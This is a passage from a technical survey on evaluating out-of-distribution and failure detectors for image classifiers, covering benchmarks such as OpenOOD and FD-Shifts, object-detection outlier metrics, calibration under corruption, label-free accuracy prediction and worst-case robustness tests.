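Computing metrics such as AUGRC requires knowing the correct answer for every test prediction. The most common experiment on outlier detectors, which follows the format of Hendrycks and Gimpel, doesn't need these answers, because an image counts as an outlier or an inlier based on which data set it comes from. The training images and the inliers come from one data set, and the outliers come from other data sets that share no classes with it, such as pictures of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

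Two data sets usually differ in more than their classes. Pictures of house numbers also differ from photographs of dogs and trucks in color and sharpness, and a detector that reacts only to those differences would still do well. Holding out some classes of a single data set avoids most of this problem. The tester trains the classifier on, say, six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and uses test images of the other four as outliers. Since all the images come from one source, they differ in little besides what they show. Papers on "open-set recognition", another name for nearly the same task, often use this design.

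Zhang and colleagues argue that six known classes and four unknown ones are too few to represent real use. The result also depends on which classes the tester holds out. There are 210 ways to choose four classes from ten, and cats are probably harder to detect as outliers when dogs are a known class than vehicles are when all four kinds are held out.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues looked at the test data in more than 100 conference papers and found so little consistency that readers could rarely compare results directly. Their 2023 benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, fixes the outliers for four inlier sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (200 of those classes). It also has versions of the two ImageNet tests that add covariate-shifted images to the inliers, but the results below come from the standard versions.

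These experiments take a lot of preparation. In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trains on 50,000 images. Of the 10,000 official test images, 1,000 are used for tuning and the other 9,000 are the inliers. The near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The far outliers are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures (Textures) and scenery (Places365). The benchmark drops 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they show things that CIFAR-10 also contains. It also excludes two popular outlier sets whose images have obvious resizing artifacts.

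To tune detectors with adjustable settings, researchers may use another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that are absent from the test. Methods that train on outliers use photographs from 597 other classes. Zhang and colleagues chose these by taking the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. They offer no training outliers for ImageNet-1K, because images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find.

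For ImageNet-1K, 45,000 images serve as inliers. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group consists of Textures, iNaturalist (nature photographs) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from a public collection). The AUROC for a group is the unweighted average over its sets, so the small NINCO set counts as much as SSB-hard.

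The benchmark covers 40 methods. Some compute a score from an ordinary trained classifier, others change how the classifier trains, with or without outliers, and a few only add altered copies of the training images. The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the inlier set, as four scores for ordinary classifiers show:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
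|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

KNN (k nearest neighbors) compares an image's features with stored features of the training images and gives a high outlier score if even the closest are far away. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer, simplifies the rest and computes the score from the resulting logits. KNN is the best of the four on CIFAR-10, and ASH is the worst. On ImageNet-1K, ASH comes first in both groups, and KNN falls below the softmax baseline on near outliers. Chance is unlikely to explain this change in ranking, because over three training runs on CIFAR-10 the near AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.002 for KNN and 0.010 for ASH.

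The Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance at detecting ImageNet-1K's near outliers. It assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that this assumption may not hold in deep networks.

The two halves of the table differ in their networks as well as their inlier sets. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a small network, ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K classifier is a larger one, ResNet-50. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with transformers, a different type of network, ASH became much worse even though the inliers and outliers stayed the same. An engineer therefore can't use the benchmark's ranking to pick a detector unless their base model and data are similar to those in the test.

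Detection of near outliers has also improved less than detection of far ones. Replacing the softmax baseline with ASH on ImageNet-1K raises the far AUROC by 0.105 but the near AUROC by only 0.022. The best near AUROC on that dataset, 0.822, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training image. At that AUROC, the familiar image still gets the higher outlier score in about 18% of pairs of one familiar image and one near outlier.

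### Results from 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark and can reproduce at least some of its figures. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reimplemented six of its detectors for ImageNet-1K, and four matched the published near AUROC to within 0.02 percentage points.

For ordinary classifiers that need no retraining, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a mean AUROC of 0.879 over the four benchmarks. The best older detector in their comparison, ReAct, which caps large activations, had 0.863. Their score, FOLD, starts from the energy of an image's logits z:

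energy = ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

FOLD measures how sharply this energy curves when the image's features h change slightly. The curvature is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and higher when the probability is split between classes. Very large features can also bring the curvature close to zero, so the method first divides h by its length raised to a power α. The result of 0.879 comes from combining FOLD with ReAct.

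This improvement is less secure than it looks. On ImageNet-1K, ASH still leads with 0.887, against 0.883 for the best version of FOLD. The best value of α also varies with the data, from near 1 for CIFAR-10 to about 0.2 for ImageNet. When Park and colleagues chose α automatically from inliers alone, the best mean fell to 0.862, which is no better than ReAct. They also average over all outlier sets, and four of the six sets for CIFAR-10 are far ones, so the overall figure mostly reflects the easier task of detecting far outliers.

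Training on outliers can help more, but the choice of training outliers affects the result. In the 2023 results, Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, had the best near AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 0.883. Its far AUROC was 0.814, lower than the 0.824 of KNN, which does not train on outliers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets, but not the digits or textures in the far sets.

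Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that giving an outlier equal probabilities for every class also discards useful information, since a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. They instead train the classifier on a softened version of its own prediction for each outlier. On CIFAR-100, their method's FPR95 was 9.11 percentage points lower than Outlier Exposure's on far outliers, but only 0.64 points lower on near ones.

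Other researchers replace the classifier with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, which can compare an image with any list of labels. A detector can give CLIP extra labels for things outside the inlier classes and flag images that match those labels better than the inlier labels. With ImageNet-1K as inliers, the CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached 0.842 on NINCO and 0.967 on Textures. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, it reached 0.918 on CIFAR-100 and 1.000 on handwritten digits. CLIP probably saw digits and many of the other outlier classes during training, so these results measure how well it sorts images by a list of classes more than how well it recognizes unfamiliar input.

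Detectors have little room left to improve on some far outliers. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score to the features of DINOv3, a large image model, on nine older pairs of inlier and outlier sets. The mean AUROC was 0.990, and six of the nine pairs gave 1.000, so those six are no longer useful for comparing good detectors.

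A method that does well on far outliers may not do well on near ones. On CIFAR-10, a method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reached 0.939 on far outliers, beating the older scores for ordinary classifiers. On near outliers it reached 0.852, below the softmax baseline's 0.880.

### Object detection

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so each test image has one outlier score. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence. It typically starts with about a thousand candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence. Each remaining box gets an outlier score, so an object without a box has no score.

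The usual test for this task, introduced in 2022, used two base models. One was trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other on driving scenes from BDD100K. The outlier images came from two large photograph collections, COCO and Open Images, and were assumed to contain none of the known classes. Every box in an outlier image therefore counted as an outlier, and every box in an inlier image counted as an inlier. AUROC measured how well the scores separated the two groups of boxes.

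*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed that the assumption was false. Many outlier images contained people, whom the models had learned to detect. Others contained dining tables, also a known class, but their labels listed only the cutlery, glasses and food. The test would count a correct detection of such a person or table as an error.

Removing these images does not fix the metric, because AUROC is computed only from predicted boxes. For one model trained on driving scenes, 59% of the Open Images outliers had no box, so the reported AUROC described only the other 41%. A box also might not contain the unknown object. In one example, the model fails to detect the camels in a picture and mistakenly predicts a "car". If that box gets a high outlier score, AUROC improves even though the camels are still undetected.

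Montoya and colleagues therefore built a new set of 7,767 outlier images, first removing known classes by label and then checking the remaining images by eye. For the Pascal VOC models they separated near outliers, such as zebras and foxes, which resemble the known horses and dogs, from far ones. They call the outliers for the driving models "farther", because those images are even less similar to the training data. They also added metrics that use the labeled position of each unknown object:

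unknown recall = unknown objects found and flagged / all labeled unknown objects

unknown precision = unknown objects found and flagged / all boxes flagged as unknown

normalized open-set error = unknown objects accepted as a known class / all labeled unknown objects

Suppose a test has 100 unknown objects. If the system flags 14 as unknown and assigns 20 to known classes, its unknown recall is 14% and its open-set error is 20%. The system does not detect the other 66 objects, and AUROC would not show this.

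They tested three types of object detector with outlier scores adapted from image classification, setting each threshold so that 95% of inlier boxes passed. AUROC and FPR95 showed no consistent difference between near, far and farther outliers, but unknown recall did show one. On average, the systems correctly flagged about 14% of near objects. Among farther objects, scores based on the model's outputs flagged about 3%, and scores based on its features flagged about 9%. The systems overlooked most unknown objects in every group.

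Near outliers are thus easier to find here than far ones, the reverse of the usual result for image classifiers. However, the models also mistook near outliers for known classes more often. A likely reason is that an object detector learns to treat everything outside its classes as background. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it, but a less familiar object gets no box, so no outlier score can flag it. Lowering the confidence cut-off would produce more boxes and might let the system find more unknown objects.

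One weakness of the new metrics is that they need complete labels. If the system correctly flags an unknown object that nobody labeled, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the older metrics as well.

### Combining pixel scores

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and an uncertainty estimator can give every pixel a score. But a system that decides whether to send a scan to a doctor needs one score for the whole scan. Researchers usually average the pixel scores, which can hide a small anomaly. For example, an unknown object of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 0.25% of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the uncertainty is 0.9 on the object and 0.05 elsewhere, the average is about 0.052, which is lower than the score of an ordinary image with an uncertainty of 0.06 everywhere.

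A sliding window avoids this by computing the average inside a small square at every position and keeping the highest value. With a square of 50 by 50 pixels, the image with the object gets 0.9 and the ordinary one gets 0.06. But the tester has to choose the window's size, and a window much larger than the anomaly dilutes it again.

A less obvious fault of averaging only the pixels above a threshold is that an image's score can fall when its pixels become more uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an image has two pixels, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.65. Only the first counts, so the image's score is 0.9. If both pixels' scores rise by 0.1, the second also counts, and the image's score falls to 0.875, the average of 1.0 and 0.75.

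Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared rules for combining pixel uncertainty scores into one score per image. They tested the rules on ten pairs of inliers and outliers, including tissue samples, lung scans, street scenes and photographs of crops, and computed the pixel scores from repeated passes with dropout. The plain average, which is the usual choice, was close to chance in six of the ten cases. It did very well when the outliers were lung scans with malignant nodules, which are larger and so raise the uncertainty over a wider area. The average works for some anomalies, but a tester who doesn't know their size in advance has little reason to rely on it.

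Two kinds of rule did best overall. One averages the uncertainty separately for each predicted class and leaves out the background, so a large empty area no longer outweighs a small object. The other computes several summaries for each image, including measures of whether uncertain pixels form clusters or edges. It then fits a probability distribution to the summaries of known inliers and gives a high score to images that are improbable under it. For crop photographs taken with a different camera setup, the second rule reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the plain average had 0.33, so the outliers usually got the lower score. But the second rule failed on tissue images from a new medical center, where the plain average did well. A detector's result in segmentation can therefore depend as much on how the tester combines the pixel scores as on the scores themselves.

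### Errors on inliers and outliers nobody chose

A high AUROC in these experiments means that a score separates the chosen outliers from the chosen inliers, not that it detects the base model's errors. As with the CIFAR-100 classifier described earlier, even a perfect outlier detector would accept every inlier that the base model misclassifies.

Guarino and colleagues also measured how well the same image scores detected poor segmentations, and in some cases the ranking reversed. On the tissue images, the combined rule was bad at separating the new medical center from the old ones but good at finding segmentation errors, because the images with the most unusual patterns of uncertainty were those the model had segmented badly, regardless of center. On microscope images of worms, the rule separated the outliers well but was worse than several simpler rules at finding errors.

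The other limitation is that a test on outliers the tester chose doesn't show how well a detector finds other kinds. Adding images to an outlier set only makes the AUROC for that set more precise. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on outliers that had entered the ImageNet validation set by mistake. One picture labeled "electric ray", for instance, shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among ImageNet's thousand classes.

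To find such images, they began with 2,597 that an earlier relabeling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each image, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 outliers and found that 962 images showed a known class. The remaining 980 were too ambiguous to use. Even among the 474 images that the relabeling project had more firmly placed outside all thousand classes, 197 contained a known object.

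These outliers went through the same collection process as the inliers, so a detector gets little help from differences between data sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers trained on ImageNet with 21 detectors and set each threshold to accept 95% of inliers. The best combination still accepted 64.4% of the outliers. For EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier, the share of missed outliers was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, with the best detector used for each set. The people who first labeled ImageNet had already mislabeled these images, so the miss rates are probably higher than for the outliers a deployed system usually meets.

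## Experiments with gradual shifts and the model's own errors

A classifier can never correctly label an outlier from a new class. When the shift is fog, blur or a new hospital, the classifier still gets some inputs right, though usually fewer as the shift grows. Robustness tests measure how many errors a shift causes. Tests of estimators measure how many of those errors the system catches. The rate of silent failures depends on both:

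silent failure rate = error rate × share of errors the system accepts

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier misreads 5% of signs in clear weather and its estimator catches 60% of the errors. The uncaught errors, or silent failures, then make up 2% of all inputs. If the classifier misreads 20% of signs in fog, silent failures rise to 8% of inputs there, even though the estimator still catches 60% of the errors. Engineers could bring the rate in fog back to 2% by improving the estimator until it catches 90% of the errors or improving the classifier until it misreads 5% of signs.

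Jaeger and colleagues report a case in which almost all of the improvement in AURC came from a more accurate classifier. In BREEDS, a test built from ImageNet, the classifier learns broad categories and is then tested on subclasses that were absent from its training data. A convolutional network classified 63.6% of these images correctly, and a vision transformer 75.9%. The softmax baseline had a failure AUROC of 0.78 for both, so confidence ranked errors below correct predictions equally well. But AURC, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 175 with the convolutional network to 105 with the transformer because the transformer made fewer errors. The comparison favored the transformer, since it was pretrained on ImageNet images and some of the "unseen" subclasses were probably not new to it.

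### Calibration under increasing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of how uncertainty estimates change as a shift grows. As the researchers corrupted test images more heavily, both accuracy and calibration got worse. Temperature scaling, which works well on data like the training data, often failed under even moderate shift, while ensembles degraded less.

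Temperature scaling fails on foggy images because the temperature is fitted on clean images, which contain no information about how quickly accuracy falls in fog. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images but has an average confidence of 95%. Temperature scaling lowers the average confidence to 90%. In dense fog, accuracy falls to 60% but the scaled confidence falls only to 80%, so the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

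Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment on foundation models for satellite images. A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain once so that others can reuse it for many tasks. The team kept the weights of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The team then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Clouds covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest severity and all of them at the highest.

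On clean images from four classification data sets, the two groups of pretrained encoders performed nearly equally. The satellite group had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, compared with 0.839 and 0.038 for the other group. Under clouds, accuracy over all 16 encoders fell to 0.34 at the third severity level and 0.15 at the fifth. ECE at the fifth level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because of overconfidence. No classifier could do well on an image that shows only cloud, but a calibrated one would become much less confident.

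ECE values this high partly measure the loss of accuracy. If average confidence stays at 0.85 while accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.15, ECE rises to at least 0.70. A low ECE under shift can therefore mean either that a classifier's confidence fell along with its accuracy or that its accuracy barely fell. Reporting accuracy at each severity separates the two cases.

The ranking of the encoders also changed. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and the third cloud severity, τ was a moderate 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE, so an encoder's calibration rank on clean images barely predicted its rank under clouds. With 16 encoders, each value of τ is imprecise, but the agreement declined with severity for all three corruptions.

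Under shift, the satellite encoders became more overconfident than the others, with an average ECE of 0.400 versus 0.241 at the third cloud severity. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' features less, although their accuracy fell just as much. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the linear classifier on top stayed confident because the features it received were still close to normal. The evidence is only a correlation across encoders that also differ in size and design, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

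None of the three remedies tested solved the problem. Temperature scaling changed the satellite encoders' ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 at the third cloud severity. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at that severity, but made calibration worse for one encoder at the fifth. These are a weak form of ensemble, because all five classifiers receive the same misleading features from a shared encoder. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it learns, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it to 0.108 on clean images.

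Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and they conclude that a system can't avoid confident errors by rejecting uncertain inputs. But the base model's accuracy limits this gain even if the confidence score is perfect. The largest possible gain is 0.093 when accuracy is 0.84 and 0.017 when it is 0.15.

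Their count of confident errors is better evidence. For about 10% of images across the corrupted tests, the corruption moved the features more than the median distance and the model made a wrong prediction with confidence above 0.9. A system that accepts predictions above that confidence would accept all of these errors.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

A badly calibrated score may still rank errors below correct predictions. Jaeger and colleagues tested this ranking under many kinds of shift in FD-Shifts, a benchmark they built in response to three faults they saw in earlier evaluations.

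The first fault is that four research communities work on preventing silent failures but rarely compare their methods. They study misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation, each with its own metrics and baselines. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The reservation score and a method by DeVries and Taylor also learn a confidence value during training, but nobody had compared these three closely related methods.

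Most evaluations also left out common causes of failure. Robustness researchers had already collected many data sets with realistic covariate shifts, but the other communities tested confidence scores almost entirely on ordinary test data or new classes. Jaeger and colleagues consider even the term "near outlier" misleading, because a photo of a familiar animal taken with a new camera is closer to the training data than an image from any new class.

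Their third objection is to the labels in outlier tests. The stated aim of outlier detection is usually to catch the classifier's failures, but the tests reward detectors for accepting misclassified inliers. For covariate shift, the labels are also arbitrary, because there is no objective point at which a blurred photograph becomes an outlier.

FD-Shifts uses the classifier's own errors as labels. Its tests of unseen subclasses include wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and BREEDS. They also include a version of CIFAR-100 in which the classifier learns 19 broad classes, each with one subclass missing from the training data. The corruption tests apply 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, producing 750,000 test images for each. New classes come from other data sets or from holding out 40%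 of the classes in one data set. FD-Shifts compares 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer.

No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this whole range. The results for the transformer on CIFAR-100 show how a score can do well on new classes and badly elsewhere (lower AURC is better):

| Test | Accuracy | AURC × 1,000, softmax baseline | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis distance | Failure AUROC, softmax baseline | Failure AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
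|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.916 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| Unseen subclasses | 0.799 | 70.0 | 158 | 0.818 | 0.576 |
| Corruptions | 0.770 | 69.0 | 83.4 | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-10 as new classes | 0.452 | 238 | 219 | 0.919 | 0.943 |

AURC values from different rows are not directly comparable. The classifier for unseen subclasses chooses among only the 19 broad classes. In the last row, every outlier counts as an error and the test leaves out misclassified inliers, so the accuracy of 0.452 is just the proportion of inliers among the test images. At that accuracy, even a score that separated inliers from outliers perfectly would have an AURC of about 189.

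The comparison within each row is fair because both scores were evaluated with a classifier of the same accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance was better only on new classes, and even then not always. With 40% of the iWildCam classes held out, its AURC was 360, against 267 for the softmax baseline. On unseen subclasses, the distance was barely better than chance at telling errors from correct predictions, probably because an unfamiliar subclass lies far from the training features whether or not the classifier assigns it to the right broad class.

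Jaeger and colleagues count two versions of the successful baseline, the ordinary softmax score and the average over repeated passes with dropout, and neither is reliably better. On tissue images from the hospitals in the training data, both versions of the transformer had an accuracy of 0.996, and the dropout version had a slightly better AURC, 0.05 against 0.09. On images from new hospitals, the dropout version's accuracy fell to 0.605, compared with 0.834 for the ordinary version, and its AURC was 304 against 62.5. Choosing the version with the better AURC on images from the training hospitals would therefore have meant choosing the one that did much worse on images from new hospitals.

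The comparison with ConfidNet shows why the classifier's accuracy matters in such a ranking. ConfidNet's developers had reported that it detected errors better than the dropout baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and FD-Shifts confirmed this. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's failure AUROC was 0.889, against 0.875 for the baseline. But averaging over dropout passes also raised the baseline's accuracy to 0.755, while ConfidNet's classifier stayed at 0.733, so the baseline had the better AURC (67.0 against 72.7, where lower is better).

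The reversal also appears with AUGRC, so AURC's heavy weighting of the most confident errors doesn't explain it. Calculated from the same accuracies and failure AUROCs, AUGRC is about 0.053 for dropout and 0.057 for ConfidNet. ConfidNet was better at finding errors, but the dropout system had fewer silent failures averaged over all thresholds.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that a rounding error had weakened the softmax baseline. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish values extremely close to 1 from 1 itself. When the highest logit exceeds the others by about 17 or more, the computer rounds the highest probability to exactly 1. Predictions with very different logits then have the same confidence and can't be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions and lowered failure AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. With 64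 bits, it affected only 2%.

The convolutional network was less confident, so rounding hardly affected it. The error therefore grows as classifiers improve, and it can make a new score look better than the baseline only because the new score uses unrounded logits. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or first dividing the logits by a temperature corrects this.

A system also needs a threshold for accepting predictions, which its designers usually choose before seeing any shifted data. Jaeger and colleagues used a method that sets the threshold on held-out clean images so that, with high probability, no more than a chosen share of accepted predictions is wrong. They set this share to 15% for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. The error rate stayed within this limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it on corrupted ones, which the guarantee doesn't cover because they come from a different distribution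 than the held-out images.

### Inliers that look different

FD-Shifts checks only whether the classifier labels a blurred dog correctly, so nobody has to decide whether the image is an outlier. Zhang and colleagues kept the outlier labels in OpenOOD but made the inliers more varied, so a good detector has to accept a cartoon of a known class while still flagging unknown classes. In their "full-spectrum" test, the inliers for ImageNet-1K include corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), drawings, cartoons and toys (ImageNet-R), and new photographs collected in the same way as the originals (ImageNet-V2). The outliers are the same as in the standard test.

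A detector that reacts to every visual change fails this test. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the result is a weighted average of two simpler tests, where w is the share of inliers with a covariate shift:

full-spectrum AUROC = (1 − w) · AUROC against original inliers + w · AUROC against shifted inliers

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 when separating outliers from the original inliers, but only 0.50, no better than chance, when separating them from shifted inliers. If half the inliers are shifted, its full-spectrum AUROC is 0.70. If the detector tends to give cartoon dogs higher outlier scores than photographs of unknown animals, its AUROC on the shifted inliers falls below 0.50, and its full-spectrum AUROC falls below 0.70.

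For most methods, AUROC on near outliers dropped by more than ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for three scores with a classifier trained in the ordinary way:

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

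GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with stored features from the training data. Both are worse than the softmax baseline on near outliers in the standard test and slightly better in the full-spectrum test. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before classifying, had the smallest drop in score, from 0.729 to 0.662.

Training the classifier to be more robust also helped the detectors. With AugMix, accuracy on the enlarged set of inliers rose from 54.4% to 57.5%, and the near AUROC of SHE rose from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result in the test. The softmax baseline gained only 0.024. SHE may have gained more because it compares features, and the more robust network gives a dog similar features in a photograph and in a drawing.

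In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) plotted the energy scores of the three groups of images to see where the confusion arises. The scores of restyled inliers overlapped heavily with those of outliers. Switching to CLIP alone did not remove the overlap, but they noticed that images close to the center of their class in CLIP's feature space stayed together across styles.

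Lu and colleagues' method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, then draws typical points near the center and unlikely points far from it. It uses the typical points to learn text prompts for the known classes and the unlikely ones to learn prompts for unknown material. The detector's score is the difference between the image's energies under the two sets of prompts. Lu and colleagues report large gains on near outliers, but the method relies on CLIP to determine what counts as a change of style, and CLIP's training data probably included many drawings and cartoons.

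The third objection of Jaeger and colleagues applies to this test. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 54.4%, so it misclassified almost half of the inliers that a good detector is supposed to accept. If a detector rejects a badly blurred image of a dog because the classifier will call it a cat, the test lowers its score, even though the rejection prevented a silent failure.

Zhang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that people wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting every shifted image would waste the classifier's ability to generalize. Both arguments are convincing for inliers that the classifier gets right. For those it misclassifies, the arguments apply only if the detector's sole purpose is to find new classes. If the evaluation excluded misclassified inliers, as FD-Shifts does in its new-class tests, detectors would still have to accept a recognizable cartoon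 but wouldn't be rewarded for accepting errors.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

All of these tests need labeled images from the shifted data, which a hospital that has just bought a new scanner doesn't have. Researchers have tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on a new data set from its outputs on that data, without labels. If confidence stayed calibrated, its average would equal the accuracy. Confidence usually doesn't stay calibrated, so the methods correct it using labeled data from the original distribution.

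One method, difference of confidences (DoC), measures how far average confidence falls between the labeled data and the new data. Another, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses a confidence threshold. If the classifier is right on 90% of the labeled images, ATC picks the threshold that 90% of them exceed. If 70% of the new images exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 70%. A third method, Agreement, uses several classifiers and relies on the observation that when models agree more often on new data, they also tend to be more accurate on it.

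Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods output a score rather than an accuracy, so the benchmark measures Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the true accuracies of the models. A value of 1 means that a method put the models in exactly the right order, and a negative value means that it tended to favor the worse ones. Five of the test sets show how much the results vary:

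| Test set | Kind of shift | ATC | DoC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected like the originals | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospitals | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 |

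The methods work well on some artificial corruptions, the type of shift that earlier papers had used most. On CIFAR-10-C, nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7, but none did on iWildCam. Good results on artificial corruptions are therefore poor evidence that a method will work in a new hospital or at a new camera site. The methods can also fail on artificial corruptions, as on ImageNet-C, where Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity and just four methods exceeded 0.7.

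The worst results came from data sets in which the classifier had learned a misleading association. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Classifiers learned to associate blond hair with women and labeled blond men as not blond with high confidence. A model that relies more heavily on such an association can be more confident and less accurate, which would explain the negative correlations on these data sets. To check whether testing on a narrow group was itself the problem, Yu and colleagues took another data set without such an association and split it by class. Five methods that can work on a single class had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on this data.

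Predicting accuracy was also slightly easier for models trained to be robust. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average correlation over the ten methods was 0.553 with ordinary training and between 0.569 and 0.620 with four kinds of robust training. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models lose less accuracy on the new data, so the methods have a smaller change to predict.

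High rank correlation is enough to choose the best of several models but not to decide whether any of them is safe to use, because a method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Any method that predicts accuracy without labels must assume that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans, but their specialists label borderline cases differently. The classifier's outputs and any accuracy predicted from them are the same in both hospitals, but its actual accuracy differs. Nine of the ten methods did well on NICO++, a collection of photographs with changing backgrounds. Yu and colleagues think this is because the images change a lot but their relation to the labels changes little.

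### Worst-case tests

Fog and new cameras don't depend on the detector's weaknesses. A person who wants an outlier to pass can choose a change for exactly that purpose. Worst-case tests measure how well a component does when the input is the least favorable one within fixed limits. The tester first defines the allowed changes, for example that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. For an outlier x and a score s, the quantity of interest is

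worst-case score of x = minimum of s(x′) over all allowed versions x′ of x

If the threshold is 0.5 and an outlier normally scores 0.8, but an allowed alteration lowers its score to 0.3, the detector misses that outlier in the worst case. For inliers, the tester looks for the highest score instead, since someone may want the system to reject valid inputs. In failure detection, the worst case is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The tester can then compute AUROC or FPR95 from the worst-case scores as usual.

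A search over altered versions rarely finds the true minimum, so a detector that passes may only have faced a weak search. A *certified bound* works from the other direction. It is a proof that the score can't fall below some value L(x) for any allowed change. If L(x) is above the threshold, no allowed change can hide that outlier. Together, the two methods bracket the true result:

share of outliers with a certificate ≤ worst-case detection rate ≤ detection rate in the search

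For example, if 40% of outliers have a certificate and the detector still catches 65% after the search, its worst-case detection rate is between 40% and 65%. A wide gap means the search was weak, the proof was loose, or both.

A certificate covers only the allowed changes, so a bound for tiny changes to pixels doesn't apply to fog, a rotated camera or a different outlier. It also can't help with an outlier that the detector misses even without any change. A detector that flags everything would have a certificate for every outlier, so the tester also has to report the share of inliers that the detector wrongly flags.

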